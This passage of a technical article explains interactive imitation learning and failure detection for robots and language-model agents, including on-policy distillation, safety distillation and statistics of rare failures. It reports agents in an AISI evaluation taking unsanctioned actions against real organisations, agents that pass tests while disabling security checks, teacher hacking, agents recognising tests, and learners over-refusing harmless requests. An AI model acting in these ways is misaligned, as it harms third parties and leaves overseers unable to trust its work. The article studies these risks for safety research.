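All of these scores depend on the particular policy or task. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, use a general reward model called Robometer-4B, which estimates from camera images and a written instruction how much of a task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system requests help in two situations:

- **Drop:** over the last 75 steps, progress has fallen almost steadily and by at least 0.05, as when a cup slips from the gripper.
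- **Plateau:** over the last 225 steps, progress shows no upward trend, as when the robot keeps missing its grasp.

In simulation, where the robot takes 20 steps a second, these periods are 3.75 and 11.25 seconds. Neither rule can apply until its period has passed.

The researchers compared Reward-DAgger with ThriftyDAgger and four other detectors on four simulated manipulation tasks, with 150 runs of each task. Diff-DAgger and UCF derive uncertainty from how a diffusion policy generates actions, SAFE trains a failure classifier on a policy's internal features, and logpZO measures how unusual the robot's observations are. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs that a detector flags and the share of successful runs that it doesn't flag. At its most accurate settings, Reward-DAgger scored at least 0.96 on every task, higher than any other method.

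Requests came later with more accurate settings. In runs that could last 40 seconds, settings with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.80 led to an average request time of 7 to 9 seconds in failing runs. For a balanced accuracy of at least 0.95, the average was 12 to 18 seconds. These times are measured from the start of the task because it is hard to say when a failure begins, so they don't show how much warning a person would get.

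Even at 0.96, most requests can be needless if failures are rare. If 0.96 meant that the robot made a request in 96% of failing runs and only 4% of successful ones, the robot with 10 failures in 1,000 runs would make about 40 needless requests and 10 useful ones. Li and colleagues chose tasks on which the initial policy both succeeded and failed fairly often, so they didn't measure detection of rare failures.

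Two rounds of correction on a real robot arm, with 1,500 steps of expert control per round, tested whether the requests led to better policies. The table gives success rates over 20 runs, so each run counts for 5 percentage points.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Putting a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
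| Moving bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Emptying a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Reward-DAgger was the only method that improved the policy on all four tasks, though most of the differences on single tasks could be due to chance. After three rounds in simulation, it had the highest success on two tasks and was close to the best on the other two.

The final policy still requested help when it did not need it. It emptied the basket unaided in 18 of 20 runs. From the same runs, the researchers computed a score by dividing the success rate with help by one plus the share of runs with a request. The score was 0.769, which with 20 runs is possible only if every run succeeded and six included a request. The robot must have completed at least four of those six by itself.

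The method also reacts only once a failure has begun to show, which Li and colleagues say limits its use where failures are dangerous or hard to undo. Like the supervisors in the Q-OIL study, it can miss danger when a robot is still making good progress.

### What conformal methods promise

A risk score of 0.7 has no fixed meaning, so engineers need a principled way to set a threshold. Conformal methods set it from past data so that one kind of error stays below a chosen rate. Suppose a team has 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the highest score in any of them. If the next successful run comes from the same source, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the new run has at most a 5% chance of crossing the threshold.

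This limits false alarms among successful runs but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch failures. A detector that produced random numbers would meet the same guarantee while catching about 5% of failures. The guarantee also stops holding once the runs no longer resemble those used for calibration, for example after the policy has been retrained.

Online versions keep adjusting as new labels arrive. In a simple form, the program predicts a range for the expert's next action. To miss 5% of the time, it widens the range by 0.95 units after each miss and narrows it by 0.05 after each hit. After N labels with M misses, the width has changed by

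0.95M − 0.05(N − M) = M − 0.05N.

Long-run coverage holds as long as the width stays within fixed limits, meaning that M/N approaches 5% as N grows, even if the expert or the learner changes.

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) applies the idea to experts who give feedback only occasionally. Its method, ConformalDAgger, requests help when the predicted range becomes too wide. In one test, a robot wiped a whiteboard and the expert switched from straight strokes to a zigzag. The range widened about halfway through the run, and the robot requested help much more often than it did with an expert who kept to straight strokes. EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger did not detect the need for more feedback, because their uncertainty measures did not account for the expert's new behaviour.

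A predicted range of actions that covers the expert's action 95% of the time does not make a robot 95% safe. Over 10,000 steps, the target allows 500 misses. If a car has to brake hard in 100 of those steps, the range can miss the right action in all 100 and still meet the target. Even if misses were independent, only 0.6% of 100-step runs would have none. Covering the expert's action can also be uninformative, since a range that includes both full braking and no braking will cover whatever the expert does. The range also covers any bad habits the expert has.

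### When the setting or the policy changes

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested how well failure detection works when the setting changes. It builds on SAFE, which reads a vision-language-action model's internal features and sets a conformal threshold from successful runs. SAFECAST adds runs with extra objects in the scene or a reworded instruction to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold.

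They tested both detectors on simulated and real robots that had to pick things up and put them elsewhere, under conditions such as clutter, different lighting and new objects. The table gives F1 scores averaged over thresholds from cautious to permissive. An F1 score is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct.

| Setting and policy | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
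|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every row. It also separated failed runs from successful ones better in all four settings, and the improvement was statistically significant in three. But on the real robot with π0, both detectors scored below a rule that always predicts failure, which does well here because about 58% of the runs failed.

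The published scores also give an idea of how many failures the detectors missed. With π0 on the real robot and a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, SAFE's F1 score was 0.169 and SAFECAST's was 0.303. If at least half of the alarms were correct, SAFE caught roughly 10% of the failures and SAFECAST roughly 20%. Lower thresholds catch more failures, but neither detector's F1 score reached 0.73 at any setting tested.

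The detectors mostly did worse when training also included different lighting, table surfaces and sentence structures than when it added only extra objects and reworded instructions. Rajaprakash and colleagues note that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee in new settings. They don't report detection delay, and they kept the policies fixed, so their results don't show whether the alarms would lead to useful corrections.

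Changing the policy causes a similar problem. In the Reward-DAgger simulations, Li and colleagues collected 50 new runs after every round to retrain or recalibrate UCF, SAFE and logpZO. On the real robot they had only 20 runs per policy, and they found recalibration with so few runs so unstable that they left the three detectors out.

Reward-DAgger kept the same settings throughout. Settings tuned on four simulated tasks worked almost as well on two new tasks as settings tuned specifically for the new tasks, with balanced accuracy 1.3 points lower on one and 0.4 points higher on the other. Tuning on fewer tasks was riskier, and using one set of three tasks lowered balanced accuracy on a new task by 11 points. The settings also depend somewhat on the reward model. With a different reward model, the marker task ended at 25% success instead of 40%.

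### Confident error

The hardest failures to detect are those where the learner's doubt is low. The copies in an ensemble usually all learn from the same data. Suppose that in every demonstration, a bright patch low in the image was sunlight on the road. Ten copies may then all drive on towards a white lorry in low sun. Their outputs hardly differ, so the doubt is close to zero. Training another ten copies on the same images would not help.

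Cai and colleagues show two moments in simulated driving when an ensemble's disagreement was a poor guide to whether the learner needed help. In the first, a car ahead turned sharply to the right and the human supervisor judged that the learner needed help, but the disagreement stayed below the threshold. Later in training, the ensemble triggered a request for help on a curve that the learner was handling well. These two examples don't show how common such errors are.

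Their broader results support the same conclusion. In states where the expert braked or turned hard, they counted how often the learner did something else. Learners trained with EnsembleDAgger or ThriftyDAgger kept departing from the expert for longer than AIM's learner did, although both methods requested more help early in training, much of it in other states.

Combining detectors that miss failures for different reasons should catch more failures. If two detectors each miss 20% of failures independently, both miss only 4%. But if each also interrupts 5% of successful runs, together they interrupt nearly 10%. Their misses are also unlikely to be independent, because neither the ensemble nor the progress score can detect a hazard that the cameras don't show.

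To find out what a detector misses, someone has to review runs in which it produced no request. With the medium threshold in the earlier example, 942 of the 1,000 runs produce no request, and two of those 942 are failures. A supervisor who reviewed 100 of the 942 at random would have only a 20% chance of seeing at least one of the failures.

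## How does the method work for language models and software agents?

A language model also acts on the results of its own earlier actions. If a coding agent opens the wrong file at turn 3, everything it reads and writes there becomes part of its input for turn 4. Recordings of a better model that opened the right file don't show how to recover from opening the wrong one.

The terms from robotics also apply to language models and software agents. The state is the text so far, including the request, the model's own output and the results of any tools it has used. The action is either the next token, which is a word or part of a word, or a whole turn, such as some reasoning followed by a command. The expert can be a person but is usually a stronger model, which this literature calls the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes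 another option, in which a copy of the learner sees a checked solution while it assesses the learner's attempt. The planning program in *Super Mario Bros.* also had information that its learner lacked.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far cloned agents drift from their expert. They took two models trained on recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and converted the text at each turn into a list of numbers to compare the models' histories with the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. Lauffer's later account, *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, points out that an agent can drift without making a mistake, because a different but reasonable approach to the problem also leads to states that the expert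 never visited.

### Training on the model's own text

In on-policy distillation, the learner writes a reply and the teacher reads it, giving its own probability for each possible token at each position. Let c be the text up to some position, p(v) the learner's probability of continuing with token v, and q(v) the teacher's. The penalty at that position is

D(c) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)),

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Training minimises the average of D over positions in text the learner wrote itself. This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and large when the learner often chooses tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

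Suppose an agent is about to write a command and only two tokens are possible, "list" and "delete". The learner gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives "list" 0.9 and "delete" 0.1. With natural logarithms, the penalty is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

If training moves the learner to 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty falls to 0.04.

The forward KL divergence weights the comparison by the teacher's probabilities instead, which gives 0.37 for the first pair. The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most when the learner is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Forward KL then pushes the learner to cover everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL pushes it to avoid what the teacher would hardly ever write.

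Many programs save computation by scoring only the token the learner wrote, with log q − log p. If the learner wrote "delete", the score is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 and training makes that token less likely. If it wrote "list", the score is +0.59 and training makes it more likely. The average score is −0.51, the penalty with its sign reversed. Song and Zheng note that lowering the probability of a bad token doesn't identify a good one. A learner that almost never produces the right token gets little direct correction towards it.

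The full sum also covers tokens that the learner didn't write, which matters for rare behaviour. The teacher's probabilities can correct an action that the learner would take only once in 1,000 visits to a state, if that state comes up, but the correction is weak. If the learner gives "delete" a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the penalty is about 0.006, more than 80 times smaller than in the first example. That would barely change an average over thousands of ordinary tokens.

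### Mixing the teacher's turns with the learner's

On-policy distillation has two practical drawbacks for agents. A weak learner often gets stuck early in a long task, so most of the teacher's feedback is on runs that have stopped making progress. The method also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) apply DAgger to whole turns. The teacher gives the response it would make in every state. With probability β, the teacher's action is carried out, and otherwise the learner's is. The learner trains to reproduce the teacher's text, so the method doesn't require the teacher's token probabilities.

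The researchers ran five rounds of 512 tasks, with β at 1.0 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the other three. This departs from the original procedure, whose guarantee requires the teacher's average share of control to shrink towards zero. With β at 0.6, the learner has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of controlling all of any given ten consecutive turns, so the data contain few long stretches of its own work. A second version lets the learner work alone for up to 40 turns before the teacher finishes the task.

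The researchers trained two small learners, with 4 and 8 billion weights, using a teacher with 30 billion. The table shows the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests that check the repair. They used 466 of its 500 tasks.

| Training | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
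| Cloning successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixing of turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

With DAgger-style mixing, the smaller learner solved about 18 more tasks than with on-policy distillation, and the larger one solved about 17 more. The similar gains make luck a less likely explanation, but on 100 held-out tasks from SWE-Gym, the collection used for training, mixing gave the smaller learner a lead of only one task. The reinforcement learning results come from training on only 293 tasks, so they are weak evidence about that method in general.

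The researchers also measured how closely the 4B learner matched the teacher in states the learner reached on its own. They had it attempt 100 SWE-Gym problems and averaged the reverse KL divergence over its tokens. With cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With both DAgger-style methods, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. After about 3,000 training samples, on-policy distillation was still near 0.126, while the DAgger-style methods were already close to 0.10.

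The rise under cloning would be expected if the learner fits the teacher's runs more and more closely while its own runs take it into situations the teacher's runs don't cover. But a low average divergence doesn't show that the learner is safe. The average can be 0.10 when the divergence is close to zero on 99 tokens out of 100 and 10 on the other, which might be the token that deletes a database.

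The researchers had another language model read each failed run and assign it one main cause. The untrained 4B learner submitted a repair in only 52% of runs, compared with at least 97% after cloning, distillation or mixing. After training, most failures were wrong repairs, edits to the wrong file or code that didn't run. These labels are a software version of the intervention log, but they cover only failures to finish the job, so they would miss an agent that repaired the fault but damaged something else along the way.

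### Letting the expert finish the task

Lauffer and colleagues developed a simpler scheme. The learner starts the task, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the program replaces it with the expert, which sees the whole history and continues to the end. The researchers call such runs on-policy expert corrections. In one run, the learner searched for a bug for 29 turns without success, and the expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

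When the expert takes over and continues to the end of the run, instead of supplying one action at a time, tests can check whether the task succeeded, and the expert has to process the learner's history only once. However, the learner controls only part of the run, and Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger's no-regret guarantee isn't known to hold in this setting.

They kept only the runs that passed the tests and trained only on the expert's part of each. The results for a learner with 32 billion weights, again on SWE-bench Verified, were as follows:

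| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None added | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| Corrections, with training on the learner's part too | 31.8% |

Including the learner's own turns in training cancelled almost the whole gain. Those turns often contain the behaviour that caused the problem, and training on them makes that behaviour more likely. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in robots, which succeeded less often when trained more often on the moments just before a correction. With a 7-billion-weight learner, however, including the learner's own turns made no difference.

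Some runs that passed every test were also harmful as training data. The learner sometimes read the same file over and over but still solved an easy task. A simple program removed runs with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. Only 3.6% of the larger learner's runs met either condition, yet leaving them in lowered its result from 40.0% to 36.4%. For the smaller learner, tested on a different set of tasks, leaving such runs in lowered the result from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it had achieved before training.

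A passed test shows that the final program works, but it shows very little about how the agent got there. An agent that switched off a security check or erased a colleague's files could also pass. If the expert did this in its part of the run, the learner would train on those turns.

Keeping only successful runs can also remove evidence of unsafe behaviour. In the larger learner's first collection, 62.3% of tasks ended in success, so the researchers discarded more than a third of the runs. This is sensible for training, but some of the discarded runs may show the learner doing something that even the expert couldn't repair, so they are the ones worth reading first in a search for unsafe behaviour.

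### When the teacher is a poor guide

All of these methods depend on the teacher giving good advice partway through another model's work. Suppose the learner writes that 17 × 6 is 92 and then starts to add 8. The next token that best fits this text is 100, but the correct answer is 110. If the teacher gives 100 a high probability, training rewards the learner for carrying the error forward.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, measured this with competition mathematics. Their teacher either solved problems from the start or continued a smaller learner's solutions from 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through, and it could not delete what the learner had written. They compared the original teacher with two versions given further reinforcement learning, one on whole problems and the other on continuing the learner's unfinished solutions. The last column gives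 the accuracy of a learner trained by each teacher with ordinary on-policy distillation.

| Teacher | Solving from the start | Continuing the learner's work | Learner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80% | 53.66% | 39.96% |
| Practised on whole problems | 61.60% | 54.15% | 39.37% |
| Practised on continuations | 60.20% | 56.70% | 41.26% |

Training the teacher on whole problems made it better at mathematics but hardly better at continuing the learner's work, and its learner did no better than the original teacher's. The teacher trained to continue the learner's work was slightly worse at solving problems alone but produced the best learner. A high score on a task is therefore weak evidence that a model can supervise another model on that task. Similarly, the human participants who taught robots steered well but were bad at labelling the robot's failed attempts.

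Ma and colleagues also let the teacher take over for short stretches while the learner was writing. This raised the learner's accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points with every teacher, and it reached 47.65% with the teacher that had practised on continuations.

Takeovers address another limit of ordinary on-policy distillation. If a learner playing a text game goes through the left-hand door when the teacher would have gone right, the teacher can penalize the choice. But the run continues behind the left-hand door, so the learner never sees what the teacher would have done in the other room. The learner's choice may also be irreversible, and may lead to states where the teacher has no useful preference between actions.

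In *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner take the first 5 or 10 turns, after which the teacher takes up to 5. The learner trains only on the teacher's turns, then starts new runs with its updated weights. Unlike Lauffer and colleagues, they keep every run, successful or not. The table shows success rates on three text-based tasks for a learner with 1.7 billion weights and a teacher with 32 billion.

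| Task | Untrained learner | On-policy distillation | Teacher continuations | Teacher alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 0.12% | 0.00% | 7.50% | 15.62% |
| ALFWorld | 19.38% | 22.25% | 40.00% | 52.12% |
| TextCraft | 23.00% | 29.50% | 55.25% | 85.50% |

On ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments, the untrained learner almost never succeeded. Teacher continuations, which demonstrate what to do next, helped, but comments on the learner's own runs didn't. Teacher continuations beat on-policy distillation by even more on two other tasks, by about 18 and 26 percentage points. On a fourth task, BabyAI, a variant of on-policy distillation with added guidance did slightly better than teacher continuations, with 67.8% compared with 67.5%. Wang and colleagues describe the work as ongoing.

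Even a teacher that continues text well has faults, and the learner can pick them up. Ma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tiapkin and others of "teacher hacking", in which closer imitation of an imperfect teacher on a fixed dataset could move the learner further from the behaviour the teacher was meant to represent. The training penalty keeps falling while this happens, so it can't be used to detect the problem. Some versions of distillation also credit a token for its effect on later text. In these, the learner can also lower the penalty by steering towards text on which it and the teacher agree, whether or not that text is good.

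A team can detect this only with a measure that doesn't come from the teacher, such as tests on the finished program or people reading a sample of runs. Such a check is easy to run for mathematics, but for harmful behaviour the check is usually another model's judgement, which may share the teacher's faults.

### Correcting harmful replies

Developers were correcting harmful outputs from language models well before these methods. Between 2019 and 2021, dialogue researchers had people try to provoke chatbots into offensive replies or slip offensive messages past a filter. The researchers then retrained the systems on the examples that worked, to correct their behaviour in the states the testers had found.

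On-policy distillation changes the second step. Given a request that elicits a harmful reply, the learner answers it in its own words and the teacher corrects that answer token by token. The teacher is often the learner itself with extra help:

- In *EOPSA* (2026), the teacher's prompt includes a hint that the request is harmful and needs a refusal, or that it is harmless and needs a full answer.
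- In *PolicyAlign* (2026), the teacher sees a written safety policy. The paper favours reverse KL because the aim is to keep the learner away from replies that break the policy, and it doesn't matter if the learner misses some acceptable ways to comply.
- *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) also gives the teacher written principles, but adjusts the teacher first, because it found that training for safety can make a model's replies less expressive.

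The learner gets none of this help, so it has to learn from the request alone when to refuse. If a hint wrongly marks a harmless request as harmful, the teacher will push the learner towards refusing it.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) directly compares training a learner on its own replies with training it on a teacher's replies. The teacher had learnt from safety-oriented data from the beginning of its training, and the learner had not. Training on its own replies made the learner more resistant to attacks than training on the teacher's replies, while largely preserving its usefulness. Training on the teacher's replies could even leave it less resistant than ordinary safety training did. The theory of covariate shift would predict this result, but the evidence comes from a single pair of small models with 1.7 billion weights each.

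In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) built a teacher that needs no hint. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, took the difference as a "refusal direction", and added it to the activity at every token. This teacher refuses every request, and a learner that copied it fully would be useless, so they restricted the penalty to the 50 tokens whose probability the alteration most consistently raised, and trained only on harmful requests. The learner wrote eight replies to each of 100 such requests.

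The table gives the average rate of harmful replies over seven sets of test requests, for open models from the Qwen and Llama families.

| Model | Before | After SafeSteer | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 1.13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 3.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 2.74% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 2.49% |

SafeSteer reduced the rate of harmful replies by about two thirds on the Qwen models but only slightly on the larger Llama model. Average scores on knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions changed by less than one percentage point for all four models. On Llama-3.2-3B, the method with the lowest rate of harmful replies lowered those scores by almost six points, so SafeSteer may still be the better choice for that model.

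A learner trained by a teacher that refuses everything may start refusing harmless requests too, and the rate of harmful replies doesn't measure this. The stable scores suggest that the learner still answers ordinary questions. They are weaker evidence that it answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) shows how easily a learner could acquire this fault. With one wording of the prompt, the teacher refused 32% of harmless requests and the learner 10%, so copying the teacher would have made the learner worse. After the researchers made a small change to the wording, the teacher refused 12% and the learner 19.5%, which made the teacher a good example to copy. They found the fault only because they had measured the teacher on harmless requests before training.

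To teach models honesty, *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses a reward instead of an expert's corrections. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model is right with probability r, answering earns r − λ(1 − r) points on average, which is positive when r exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 9, when it is more than 90% sure. On logic puzzles, higher penalties produced more cautious models. Correcting the model instead would require a teacher who knows what the learner knows, which is hard to arrange, because a teacher who knows the answer would change "I don't know" to a confident statement that the learner can't justify.

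There is little direct evidence that on-policy correction makes language models safer. Most of it comes from small models that learnt to refuse written requests and were tested on fixed lists of similar requests. Refusal is also a narrower skill than staying within authorised scope. Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a failing program, and at turn 23 it comes across a password for a live customer database. Nobody has made a harmful request for it to refuse, but it has to recognise that using the password goes beyond its task. An expert can correct the agent in that situation only if a training run reaches it.

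### The risk of collecting the states

The agent has to act to reach such states. A chatbot's bad reply can stay in a file that only researchers read, but a software agent's commands take effect, and a harmful one may do damage before an expert labels it. The drone researchers had the same problem with crashes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described an example in its August 2026 *Incident Report*. Its staff gave several models a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs, with live internet access. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The runs were for evaluation, not training, but the same kind of run would be needed to collect the states an agent reaches and correct its actions in them.

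The figure of 10 in 122 can't be used to estimate how often agents would do this elsewhere, because AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, some tasks were misconfigured so that they seemed unsolvable within the rules, and the instructions didn't forbid this use of the internet. The way AISI found out matters for data collection, because nothing was monitoring the runs as they happened and it was the institute's general security monitoring that detected unusual traffic. AISI has since decided to restrict network access more finely, monitor evaluations in real time and require a reason for any internet access.

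A team that collects corrections could take the same precautions and also check commands before they run. In Li, Qiang and colleagues' procedure, the teacher already proposes an action at every turn before the learner's action takes effect. A program could compare the two actions and block a command that goes beyond what the task allows. This works only if the teacher or the program recognises the problem. Like a takeover, blocking a command also prevents the team from seeing what the agent would have done next.

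Running the agent in a sealed environment with simulated tools lets the run continue without real damage. But the states the agent reaches there may differ from those in real use, and it may recognise that it is being tested. Connecting the environment to the real internet makes the states more realistic, but it also makes the agent's mistakes more dangerous.

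## What do clean test runs show about rare unsafe behaviour?

Suppose a team has trained an agent through several rounds of correction, and the latest version completes 1,000 test runs without doing any harm. This is good evidence that harm is uncommon, but weak evidence against a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, because an agent with that failure rate would usually complete 1,000 runs without failing.

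### How a low loss can hide a disaster

The training score is even less informative, because a rare mistake hardly changes an average over states. If a learner is wrong in every state of some dangerous set and right everywhere else, and those states make up 0.0001 of the states it visits, its imitation loss is only 0.0001.

For the same loss, the number of runs that contain dangerous states depends on how those states are spread. In runs of 1,000 steps, a loss of 0.0001 means one wrong action per ten runs on average. If dangerous states come singly, about one run in ten contains one, but if they come in stretches of 100, as when a lorry stays in view for several seconds, only one run in 1,000 contains any.

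As with the T²ε bound, the team has to multiply DAgger's uTε limit by the cost of the worst step if that cost is more than 1. With u = 2, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 0.2. If a fatal crash has a cost of 1 million, the limit rises to 200,000, or a fifth of a fatal crash per run. To lower the limit to one crash in a million runs, the loss ε would have to fall to 5 in 10 billion.

### What DAgger's sampling term allows

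A team can't observe the true loss and has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. Ross and colleagues therefore add a term for sampling error to their guarantee. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the team collects m runs in each of N rounds, the term at confidence 1 − δ is

√(2 log(1/δ)/(mN)),

where log is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, this comes to √(2 × 3.00/1,000), or about 0.077. Even if the measured loss were zero, the guarantee would still allow a true loss of 0.077, which is 77 wrong actions in a run of 1,000 steps. The term shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it to 0.0001 would take about 600 million runs.

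This is an upper bound, not an estimate of the learner's loss. The proof assumes little more than that the loss on each run lies within a fixed range, so the bound must also hold for learners whose loss varies widely from one run to the next. For 20 runs the term is 0.55, which would allow a wrong action in more than half of all steps. But in the 2011 experiments, the kart had stopped falling off its track after 20 laps.

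Ross and colleagues suggest that a sharper analysis might reduce the number of runs needed from order T² log(1/δ) to order T log(T/δ). With 1,000 steps and 95% confidence, that is a reduction from 3 million runs to about 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The remaining error would still be of order 1/T, or 0.001 per step, ten times the loss of the learner that gets every dangerous state wrong.

### How many clean runs are enough?

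A team can learn more about rare failures by freezing the policy and counting the failures in fresh runs. Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n runs are clean is then (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The team can rule out any p for which that chance is below some small value δ, and the largest p it can't rule out is

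p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and p is roughly 3/n.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show that about 45 clean runs are enough to conclude, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. The table gives the numbers for rarer failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for 90% confidence | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Chance of seeing such a failure in 1,000 runs |
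|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 63% |
| 0.01% | About 23,000 | About 30,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.0001% | About 2.3 million | About 3 million | 0.1% |

If any runs fail, the team needs more of them. GS and colleagues calculate that, to support the claim that the failure rate is below 5% at 90% confidence, the team needs 77 runs if one fails, 184 if five fail and 306 if ten fail.

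A confidence of 95% means that if the policy's failure rate were at the limit, only one such test in 20 would come out clean. A company that tested 20 policies with that failure rate should therefore expect one to pass. The 95% is not the probability that the policy is safe.

Whether a limit of 0.0001 is good enough depends on how widely the company deploys the policy. A fleet of cars that makes a million drives a day would have 100 failures a day at that rate.

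### HG-DAgger's clean kilometre

A short test without failures establishes little about rare unsafe behaviour, as the vehicle test of HG-DAgger shows. Kelly and colleagues counted no collisions for the policy trained with HG-DAgger, and one collision in about a kilometre of driving for each of the policies trained with behavioural cloning and DAgger.

If the HG-DAgger policy drove about a kilometre without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is about 0.003 per metre. That is roughly three times the rates observed for the two policies it beat. A policy that collides once per kilometre on average would drive a kilometre without a collision 37% of the time. If the parked cars were about 30 metres apart, as in training, the test car passed only about 33, and the upper bound on its chance of hitting each one is about 9%.

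The result for leaving the road is stronger. The cloned policy left the road six times, or about 0.0058 times per metre. At that rate, it would drive a kilometre without leaving the road only 0.3% of the time. The test therefore supports the claim that HG-DAgger kept the car on the road better than cloning did, but it doesn't show that HG-DAgger did better than DAgger, whose policy left the road only once. All these figures come from five obstacle layouts, so they are weak evidence about other roads.

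### Which runs count as evidence?

The formula assumes a fixed policy, but interactive training keeps changing it. If a team makes 100 runs in each of ten rounds, only the last 100 test the final policy, and only if the team doesn't then train the policy on them. The team can't simply add the earlier clean runs to the total, because more training sometimes makes a policy worse.

In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, for example, Jiang and Yang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a controller to land a simulated aircraft, and saved a copy after every million training steps. The copy from 7 million steps landed safely in 94.1% of tests, the copy from 8 million in 87.2%, and the copy from 10 million in 95.7%.

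They also propose a rule for approving a frozen controller. A landing counts as safe only if it meets every limit on position, speed, pitch and contact with the ground. Before testing, the program treats all success rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After each fresh landing, it updates the probability that the true success rate is at least 95%. It approves the controller when this probability reaches 0.95, rejects it when the probability falls to 0.05, and otherwise continues testing. Each test runs for at least 30 landings and at most 100.

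Of the 12 controllers they tested, the rule approved one, rejected nine and left two undecided. One of the undecided controllers was the copy with 95.7% success. It would have passed a requirement of 95% observed success, but the probability that its true success rate was at least 95% was only 0.57.

This kind of answer is easier to interpret than a confidence level, but it needs about as much evidence. The rule approves a controller after 58 landings without a failure, compared with 59 in the table above. If the rule required a success rate of 99.99%, 1,000 clean landings would give only a 9.5% probability that the controller meets it. A more favourable starting assumption would reduce the number of landings needed, but the approval would then depend on that assumption. Jiang and Yang acknowledge that they didn't repeat the whole procedure many times to find out how often it approves a bad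 controller.

Choosing the policy that does best in validation, as DAgger does, creates another bias. Suppose a team has 20 candidates that each fail in 5% of runs, and tests each one in 45 runs. Each candidate has about a 10% chance of finishing without a failure, so there is an 88% chance that at least one does. If the team picks that candidate, its clean record is largely luck, so the team has to test it again on fresh runs.

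Repeated checking has a similar effect. GS and colleagues suggest that a team could start with few runs and add more only while a pass still looks feasible. Suppose the team accepts a policy after 45 clean runs, and otherwise continues to 77 runs and accepts it if only one run has failed in total. A policy that fails in 5% of runs would then pass 14.5% of the time, instead of the intended 10%. Adaptive testing can still save effort, but it needs stricter limits at each check.

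Supervised runs are also hard to score. When a safety driver takes the wheel and prevents a crash, the run ends without a failure, but it has tested the car and the driver together. The team can count every takeover as a failure, though some takeovers will have been unnecessary. If it counts only crashes, the car may look safe only because the driver intervened.

### Many runs in a few places

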